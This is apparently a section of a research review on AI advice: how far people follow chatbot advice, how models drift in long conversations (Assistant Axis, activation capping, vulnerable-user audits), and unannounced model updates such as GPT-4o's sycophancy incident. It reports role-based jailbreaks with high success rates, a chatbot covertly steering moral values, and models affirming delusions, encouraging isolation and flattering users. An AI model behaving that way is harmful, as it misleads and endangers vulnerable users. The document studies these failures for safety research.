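Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should have started with similar views. If people could discount the effect of the advice, the groups should also have given similar answers about what they would have thought without it, but these answers differed in much the same way as their actual judgements. This is good evidence that people underestimated the advice's influence.

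The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who later identified both the advisor and the advice correctly. They had planned this exclusion, but the people who remember advice may be those it influenced most. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it or both changed people's minds.

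### Experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) gave 1,814 people one of four decisions to make, along with advice written by GPT-4 and credited to either ChatGPT or an expert. A separate comparison group of 111 people in Japan received no advice. Cramér's V measures how strongly choices depended on the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

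| Decision | Cramér's V | Effect of advice credited to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | 0.26 | Shifted choices |
| Trolley, bridge | 0.09 | None detected |
| 90,000 yen now or 100,000 in a year | 0.20 | Shifted choices only towards waiting |
| Male surgeon with 20 years' experience or female surgeon with 30 | 0.35 | Shifted choices |

The bridge result conflicts with the earlier experiment. Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions driven by negative emotions, but the participants' nationality, the arguments used and the earlier study's exclusions could all have contributed to the difference. Ikeda also asked GPT-4 to argue for each option, so his results show that its advice influences people but not that the model contradicts itself.

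*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined how advice affects people's judgements about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. GPT-4o wrote advice supporting the selfish option and advice supporting the altruistic one. Among 189 people in Britain, those who read the selfish advice gave judgements about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than the model, but the same advice influenced them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the model.

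The second study tested whether people discount advice from a model that has already performed badly. The 490 participants first judged a dilemma, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. For example, the useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice −33 on average, compared with 38 for the useful version. Both groups then saw the same sensible advice on the dilemma they had first judged, and the model's earlier performance made no detectable difference to how much they changed their judgements. After that one answer, the average rating of the useless version rose to about zero.

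Judgements moved by 18.5 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Nobody answered twice without advice in between, so some of this movement is probably ordinary variation in where people put a slider. Landes and colleagues had also chosen both dilemmas from the three in the first study on which advice credited to the model had made a significant difference.

In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, similarly found that people followed advice as readily without an argument as with one. They suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Their experiment used ChatGPT's answers from December 2022, so it isn't evidence about newer models.

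People in these studies seem to have checked whether each reply was plausible and given little weight to the model's track record. Someone checking this way would notice the potted plants but could miss two sensible answers that contradict each other, like the pairs of legal analyses in which an expert found no unsound reasoning.

### Members of the public with medical scenarios

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these experiments can't show whether the advice made people's decisions worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used medical cases for which doctors could set correct answers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

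The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group from August to October 2024.

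The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Model users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

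Models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, and users then left many of the conditions that models had mentioned out of their answers. The size of the drop in correct answers depends partly on the scoring, which required only one correct condition and didn't penalise wrong ones. This favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison for level of care avoids this problem because each answer was one of five options. The gap between models alone and people using them was smaller on that measure, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant.

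Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One gave a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the best-known pair of transcripts, from a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The pair therefore doesn't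 show how much of the difference was due to chance and how much to that detail. Separating them would require sending each message many times, as the studies of repeated cases did. Whatever the cause, the first answer was dangerous, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

The study also tested whether evaluations without real users could have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, yet in several cases exam scores above 80% corresponded to scores below 20% among real users. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people varied much more, and the simulated results predicted real users' results only weakly for level of care and not at all for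 conditions. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have overestimated how accurate the advice was and how consistently people would benefit from it.

All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it's unclear whether real users would do better with them. A model that asks about missing symptoms could fix much of the first problem. More medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't fix it, since these models already named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time when they had all the facts.

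### What one user can observe

Each participant in the trolley experiment saw only one answer, so none of them could notice that ChatGPT's answers contradicted each other. Most people who ask for advice also see only one answer, which is weak evidence of how consistently a model gives that advice. For example, a model that recommends seeing a doctor 90% of the time is only 1.5 times as likely to give that answer as one that recommends it 60% of the time.

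Asking again helps slowly. If a user asks *n* times in separate conversations and always gets the same advice, the highest rate of different advice that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model gives the same answer every time a prompt is run, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a different answer next time is 95% after one run, 45% after five and 26% after ten. It falls below 5% only after 59 runs. Researchers can run a prompt that often, but hardly any user would. Someone who asks a medical question again a week later may also have new symptoms or choose different words, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model is erratic.

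People seem to react to contradictions they can see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictory statements as a sign of unreliability. In a larger experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions using prewritten responses attributed to a fictional model. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three may have been less convincing for other reasons.

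A contradiction within one response is much easier to see than a difference between two users' responses. Explanations without contradictions made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error. Links to sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

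Showing users several possibilities may not be enough either. The models in the medical study suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But these were alternatives within one conversation, and people might react differently to two answers that openly disagree.

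A model's confident manner could raise people's trust without improving their decisions. One participant in the medical study justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". The GPT-4o group was also more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, though its decisions were no better. This shows that trust can be higher even when decisions are no more accurate, but not that tone was the cause, since the groups using the other two models showed no such difference. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that added expressions of uncertainty to models' answers or highlighted the uncertain parts. Only some of these changes helped people rely on the right answers.

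### From scenarios to real decisions

People may describe an imagined headache less carefully than a real one, because they have less at stake. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied people's real problems. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

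Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed even high-stakes advice, meaning advice that was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice had no lasting effect on well-being beyond that of a chat about hobbies.

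These figures are self-reports, and the control group's 59.5% suggests that people readily say yes to this question. Following a suggestion about a hobby also has smaller consequences than changing jobs. The trial is still the best evidence here that people act on a model's advice, but it did not test whether a second conversation would have given them different advice.

A chatbot's influence can also outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. They were unaware of the attempt, but their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The study was small and the persuasion deliberate, so ordinary advice may have a weaker effect. But if an answer that a model gave by chance can have a similar effect,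 correcting the model later won't undo the change in the person who read it.

None of these studies both followed people through real decisions and reran their requests to see what else the model might have advised. The evidence that a chatbot failed to improve people's medical choices comes from volunteers who weren't ill. The legal experiments tested only the models' answers, not what clients did with them. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that advice can vary with the gender, financial literacy and AI experience reflected in the prompt. The yen experiment shows that advice can change a hypothetical choice about money, but it didn't test whether advice changes what people do with their savings.

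## Drift during long conversations

The accumulating history of a long conversation can make a model behave differently at the end than it did at the start. People who use a model as a companion may talk to it for hours, and someone working through a diagnosis or a divorce can exchange dozens of messages in one sitting. Most tests of models' advice stop after a single reply, so they can't detect this change.

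In 2024, Li and colleagues gave an early demonstration of persona drift by having Meta's Llama 2 70B talk to a copy of itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes the result as significant drift within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to "attention decay", meaning that as the conversation grew, the model gave less weight to the system prompt that defined its character. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so the eight-round figure is not an estimate for current assistants.

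That experiment tested characters assigned by a system prompt. Observers also saw such characters fade in the questionnaire study with ADHD personas. Most people talk to an assistant whose only character is the one its developer trained into it. It is harder to measure whether this default character also drifts, because there is no written description to compare it with.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

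In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called *activations* and updates them in a series of steps called layers. Anyone with the model's weights can read these numbers.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They chose questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each response played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. For each role, they then averaged the activations over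 all the tokens in the remaining responses, at a layer about halfway through the model. This average is the *role vector*, a numerical representation of the model playing that character. They computed the same average for the default assistant, using neutral system prompts or none.

Next, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. These models' characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

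Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as a difference between two averages:

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The average on the right covers only roles that the model played fully. To place a new reply on the axis, they average its activations h over all its tokens and compute the projection

p = h · v = Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ

with v scaled to length 1. A high p means that the model's internal state resembles the default assistant's, and a low p means that it resembles the state of a model playing someone else.

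Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 1) for the assistant and (1, 1) for the roles. The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A reply with activations (2, 5) has a projection of 2 onto this direction, a third of the way from the roles to the assistant. Its second activation doesn't affect the projection. Real activations also contain much that is unrelated to character. Across ordinary chat responses, the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation.

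The researchers also changed the model's activations along the axis to test whether it influences behaviour or merely correlates with it. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to drop its identity as an AI and claim a human name or birthplace. Pushing it towards the assistant end made it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this test assigned the model a character willing to help with something harmful. With the activations unchanged, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the harmful question on its own.

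### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having a stronger model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user to check that the results didn't depend on one simulated user's habits.

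In the coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further away from it. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, so the subject of a conversation predicts fairly reliably whether these models will drift.

The researchers then looked at which individual messages came before replies at each end of the axis. Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the model close to its default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

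A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and doesn't drift steadily as the conversation gets longer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far. The 10% figure is also low partly because a change in position depends on the previous message as well as the current one.

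One of the paper's case studies fits this interpretation. Qwen began far from the assistant end because the first message gave it the role of someone who trades in illegal information. When the user started asking for ordinary explanations, the model returned to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. A model that has drifted can come back within the same conversation, at least partly.

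Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant makes bad behaviour more likely. They gave each model a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next, using 2,750 different openings and 440 questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained about 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end. The character mattered too, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

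In this test, the distance came from an assigned role rather than from a long conversation. The evidence that gradual drift leads to harm comes from a handful of case studies with simulated or role-played users. In one, Qwen first answered questions about AI consciousness cautiously, but as the user's beliefs grew more delusional, it ended up assuring the user that their worried family couldn't see what the user saw. In another, it promised exclusive companionship to a user who was cutting off everyone else. Llama failed in a similar way with a user who hinted at suicide. These cases show that such failures can happen and that the model's position on the axis fell as they happened, but there are too few to show how common they are.

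### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant's usual range makes harm more likely, one remedy is to stop the model from leaving it. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*, although it sets a floor. At selected layers, the software replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. It changes no other direction, so in principle the model can still discuss the same subject in the same detail.

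The researchers applied this method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold τ close to the default assistant's average. It did not make the models worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, even though it also adjusts ordinary replies, many of which must fall below that average. It reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%.

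That reduction starts from a very high rate. If such prompts succeed 65% to 89% of the time, after a 60% cut 26% to 35% of them still get harmful answers. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

The jailbreak test didn't involve long conversations, which is a bigger gap for people who have them with a model. The evidence that capping prevents gradual drift comes from replaying the case studies with the same user messages. The capped models gave more measured answers about AI consciousness, encouraged isolated users to contact other people and recognised suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. But a real user would have responded differently to these replies, so a replay can't show how the whole conversation would have gone.

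The three models were also much smaller than leading commercial assistants, and none was using step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the method works in larger reasoning models. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply it. Companion apps raise a further problem, because their developers may choose a character far from the assistant, and a floor on this one axis could weaken the character users want. In the jailbreak case study, the capped model still played its role while declining to help with anything illegal, which is encouraging but only a single example. Related methods track separate traits such as sycophancy instead of one overall axis.

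### Recurring end states

To study where models end up after they drift from a default, Ko and Geiping (June 2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. One side was told to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between two different models from a set of seven.

Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that replies on different topics could be compared. When a model debated itself, its replies began close to those of the other models and moved towards a region of its own. They call these regions *attractors*, a term for states that a system tends to settle into.

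One of their statistics gives weaker support for this than it seems to. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies, and treat any result above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals

(distance between their centres)² + spread of the first group + spread of the second group

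The result therefore can't be below 1, and two models with identical final replies would score 2. The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions across three random seeds, and models still separated when neither side had to defend a position.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were 23.6% closer together on average than when each debated itself. Some models moved much more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would have on its own) to 1 (it moved fully to its partner's end state), GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models also picked up habits from their partners, commenting more on the conversation itself when debating Claude Haiku and becoming more flattering when debating GPT-4o mini. Their opinions didn't always converge. Several models moved towards neutral positions, but Grok 4.1 kept its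 strong stance throughout.

Ko and Geiping also cite a case reported by Anthropic in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other freely. In over 90% of those conversations, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to mostly symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's positive tone, and the exaggeration builds up over many turns.

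Conversations between models are weak evidence about where companion users' conversations end up, because a person interrupts the drift by changing the subject, disagreeing or leaving. They may be more relevant to users who mostly agree with the model and repeat its language. They also show that drift can be predictable. If a model's conversations tend to end up in the same place, researchers can find this out before release.

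### An audit of 810 simulated conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They made 30 user profiles by pairing each of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a belief or a close relationship with the chatbot. They ran three conversations per profile with each model, 810 in total.

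Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe response. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 graded whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded single exchanges, both on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, fastest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. The increase was earlier and sharper when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorify their experiences. Conversations with psychologically healthy simulated users scored lower for concerning behaviour overall.

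The researchers sorted the conversations into four types according to how the scores changed:

- **Low risk:** scores stayed low throughout.
- **Gradual escalation:** scores climbed over many turns.
- **Early escalation:** scores rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** scores rose and then fell.

The recovery group shows that a bad reply doesn't always lead to worse ones. However, the four types are not clearly separated. On a standard measure of separation between groups, where the maximum is 1, dividing the conversations into four groups scored 0.32 and dividing them into three scored 0.31. The four types are better understood as convenient labels for parts of a continuous range than as distinct kinds of conversation.

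The statistical test for the rise has 7,289 degrees of freedom, more than the 6,329 turns in the conversations. This is most likely because Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in short conversations up to turn ten by repeating the last score, as they did when sorting the types. Because conversations stopped early when the chatbot failed, this would repeat many high scores in the later turns and exaggerate the rise. As a check, they continued the shortened conversations to ten turns, and they report that this made a negligible difference to the outcomes. The rise is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

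Average scores differed considerably between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Since Claude models had played the users and done the grading, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest, but the change shows that a score can depend heavily on which models play the user and grader. Newer models scored lower than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. The newest models in the audit date from 2025, so these figures may overstate the problem in later models.

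In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or higher with a safer one, then let the conversation continue. At least 518 of the 810 conversations contained such a reply. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations, and the difference didn't measurably shrink. A model's own earlier reply therefore has a lasting effect on its later replies. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, and some of it may have come through the simulated user, who also responded to the safer reply. Rewriting the user's preceding message to be calmer also made the chatbot's next reply safer, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters a great deal.

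### Fixed and adaptive pressure

In Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, the main measure is when a model first crosses a boundary.

GPT-5.2 wrote 50 simulated patients and played them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. It also judged each reply against criteria set in advance for that patient. Breaches included promising that everything would certainly be fine, acting as a therapist, presenting the model as the user's main support, confirming a harmful belief and condoning self-harm. Each conversation ended at the first breach.

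Under fixed pressure, the patient followed a planned sequence from everyday worries to more demanding requests, whatever the model replied. Under adaptive pressure, GPT-5.2 checked each reply for signs of weakening and chose the next message accordingly.

| Model | Breached, fixed | Breached, adaptive | Average turn of breach, fixed | Average turn of breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
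| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |

Breaches occurred in 87.3% of conversations under fixed pressure and 88% under adaptive pressure, but the average time to the first breach fell from 9.21 turns to 4.64 when the pressure was adaptive. About half of all breaches were promises of certainty or zero risk, while direct medical advice was rare. Breaches were more common in Chinese than in English.

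A high breach rate over 20 turns doesn't by itself mean that a model is drifting. A constant chance of just under 10% per turn would produce a breach in 87% of conversations, with the average breach at about turn 7. Under fixed pressure, the average breach came later, so the risk must have grown during the conversation. But the patients' requests were also designed to become more demanding, which could explain the growth even if the model became no more likely to give in to the same request.

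Under adaptive pressure, the average breach came before turn 7, so most of the risk was at the start. Models that got through the first few turns were less likely to fail in each later one, perhaps because some patients were easier to handle. Here the kind of pressure mattered more than the length of the conversation. A user in acute distress who keeps pressing for a promise could get one within five turns, so a safeguard that only takes effect in very long conversations would come too late.

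### Telling drift from adaptation

A model should adapt its tone to what a person tells it during a conversation. If someone mentions a bad day in their second message and a bereavement in their twelfth, the reply to the twelfth should be gentler, and this change is not drift. If they instead write in the twelfth message that they have stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is all they need, a reply that encourages this is a failure, but it is evidence of drift only if the model would have answered the same message better at the start.

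The direct test would be to send the same message at turn 1 and after different 15-turn conversations, many times each, and compare the replies. Neither audit did this. In both, the user's requests escalated, so the difficulty of the request rose with the number of turns. The experiment with rewritten replies comes closest, because it changed the history while keeping the same model and user profile, and it found a modest effect.

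Movement along the Assistant Axis has the same ambiguity. A model that writes a sad poem on request moves away from the assistant end, as it should. Even harmful movement can be predictable. If a model reliably becomes too agreeable after ten emotional messages, its disposition, P(behaviour | context), is stable, but tests with short contexts don't reveal it.

The rates are also hard to interpret because both audits instructed their simulated patients to look for failures. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open mental health chatbots that gave appropriate crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a user mentioned suicide directly. A simulated patient that searched systematically for weaknesses found 67 distinct ways in which longer conversations went wrong, while one that chose its approach at random found 29 with the same computing budget. All three chatbots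 missed some crises that users revealed indirectly over several turns. Passing a single-message test therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is safe in a conversation, but the number of failures found depends on how systematically the tester searches.

Graders also make mistakes, and longer conversations give them more chances to do so. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies and a single flag fails the whole conversation, a model that behaves perfectly for 20 turns would still fail 46% of the time. Cheng and colleagues checked the conversations of 20 randomly chosen patients by hand to make sure that the recorded breaches met the criteria, which reduces this worry. But the same model played the patient, planned the pressure and judged the result, so it could steer the conversation towards the phrases it would then count as breaches.

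Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their grader more thoroughly by having 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges without knowing which model had written the replies. The grader's scores correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, slightly more than the doctors' scores correlated with each other (0.41). The grader is therefore about as good as another doctor, but doctors don't agree very closely on what is concerning. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average before comparing, so the correlation shows whether the grader and the doctors ranked replies similarly, but not whether the grader's scores were too harsh. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the grader on whole conversations (0.73 out of 1), though someone from outside the team would have been a stronger check.

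The doctors found the simulated users' messages realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average, but the ratings don't measure how often real users write such messages. These studies are good evidence that long conversations can go wrong in ways that short tests miss, and reasonable evidence about which users and requests bring out the problem, but they don't measure what share of real conversations go wrong. The audit also tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the consumer products' system prompts, filters and memory.

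### OpenAI's safeguards and later measurements

The clearest evidence of this problem in real products is a provider's own admission. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. It gives the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI described this as parts of the model's safety training degrading. More precisely, the training's influence on the replies weakens as the conversation takes up more of the context, while the training itself stays the same. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

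OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations. If reliability is 95% for each reply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 equally difficult replies would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. Ordinary conversations should fail much less often, because few contain 20 replies that difficult.

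The company's tests address one weakness of the outside audits. In the system card for its next model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that its offline evaluations typically use very long conversations in which earlier turns contain undesirable replies from past models. They test whether a model can recover from those replies, which is close to what a test of drift needs to measure. OpenAI describes these tests as near the worst case and separately measures live conversations to estimate how common problems are. The failure rate in the offline tests therefore can't be used as an estimate of the rate in live conversations, or the reverse.

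OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a user would have good reason to treat those two models differently. The results come from OpenAI's own tests, which it designed to be difficult.

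The same update deals with risks that build up over several conversations. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

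Starting a new chat removes the accumulated history that may have led the model astray, but it also removes the warning signs that should make the model more careful. Notes that carry only those warning signs into the new chat could keep the benefit of starting over, provided the notes are accurate and the model uses them well.

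## Updates to deployed models: incident reports and disclosure

The model behind a chat may have changed since the user's last conversation. Providers retrain deployed models, edit their system prompts and alter the surrounding software, sometimes without telling anyone. The most detailed accounts of these changes are the incident reports that developers publish after something has gone wrong. The reports contain details that no outsider could obtain, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed, and the company responsible decides what to include.

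### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence came from outside the companies. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
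| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Passed a medical licensing exam's questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Wrote code that worked as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that worked once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |

Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The two rows on code are an example of this difficulty. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the file invalid, but with the marks removed it solved more problems than the March version.

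*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, argued that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not capability. The first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In the response's own test of 500 composite numbers (ones that aren't prime), the March model almost always called them prime and the June model almost always called them composite. The response concluded that both models were guessing.

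Chen and colleagues later made half their numbers composite, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of composites. The response excluded numbers with a divisor below 30, which leaves only about one in 20 of the composites in that range. The March version could apparently identify composites with small divisors. The June version mostly did not reason step by step as instructed, and it called nearly every number composite. It may still have been able to tell primes from composites, but users giving it the same prompt no longer benefited from that ability.

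Chen and colleagues also compared some of the changes with the variation between repeated runs of the same version. They found that 27% of GPT-3.5's opinion-survey answers changed between versions, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they ran each version twice. GPT-4's medical exam score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4 and 8 answers in every 100 must therefore have gone from right to wrong, with improvements elsewhere offsetting any loss beyond 4.2 points. A stable average score is weak evidence that a particular answer stayed the same after an update.

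These were separately named versions, so the study shows how much two releases can differ, but not how often a provider changes a model without announcing it. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers over several months. ChatGPT's results changed between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable in between. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI having replaced the model twice.

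### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had expected a fairly subtle change and hadn't announced it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident.

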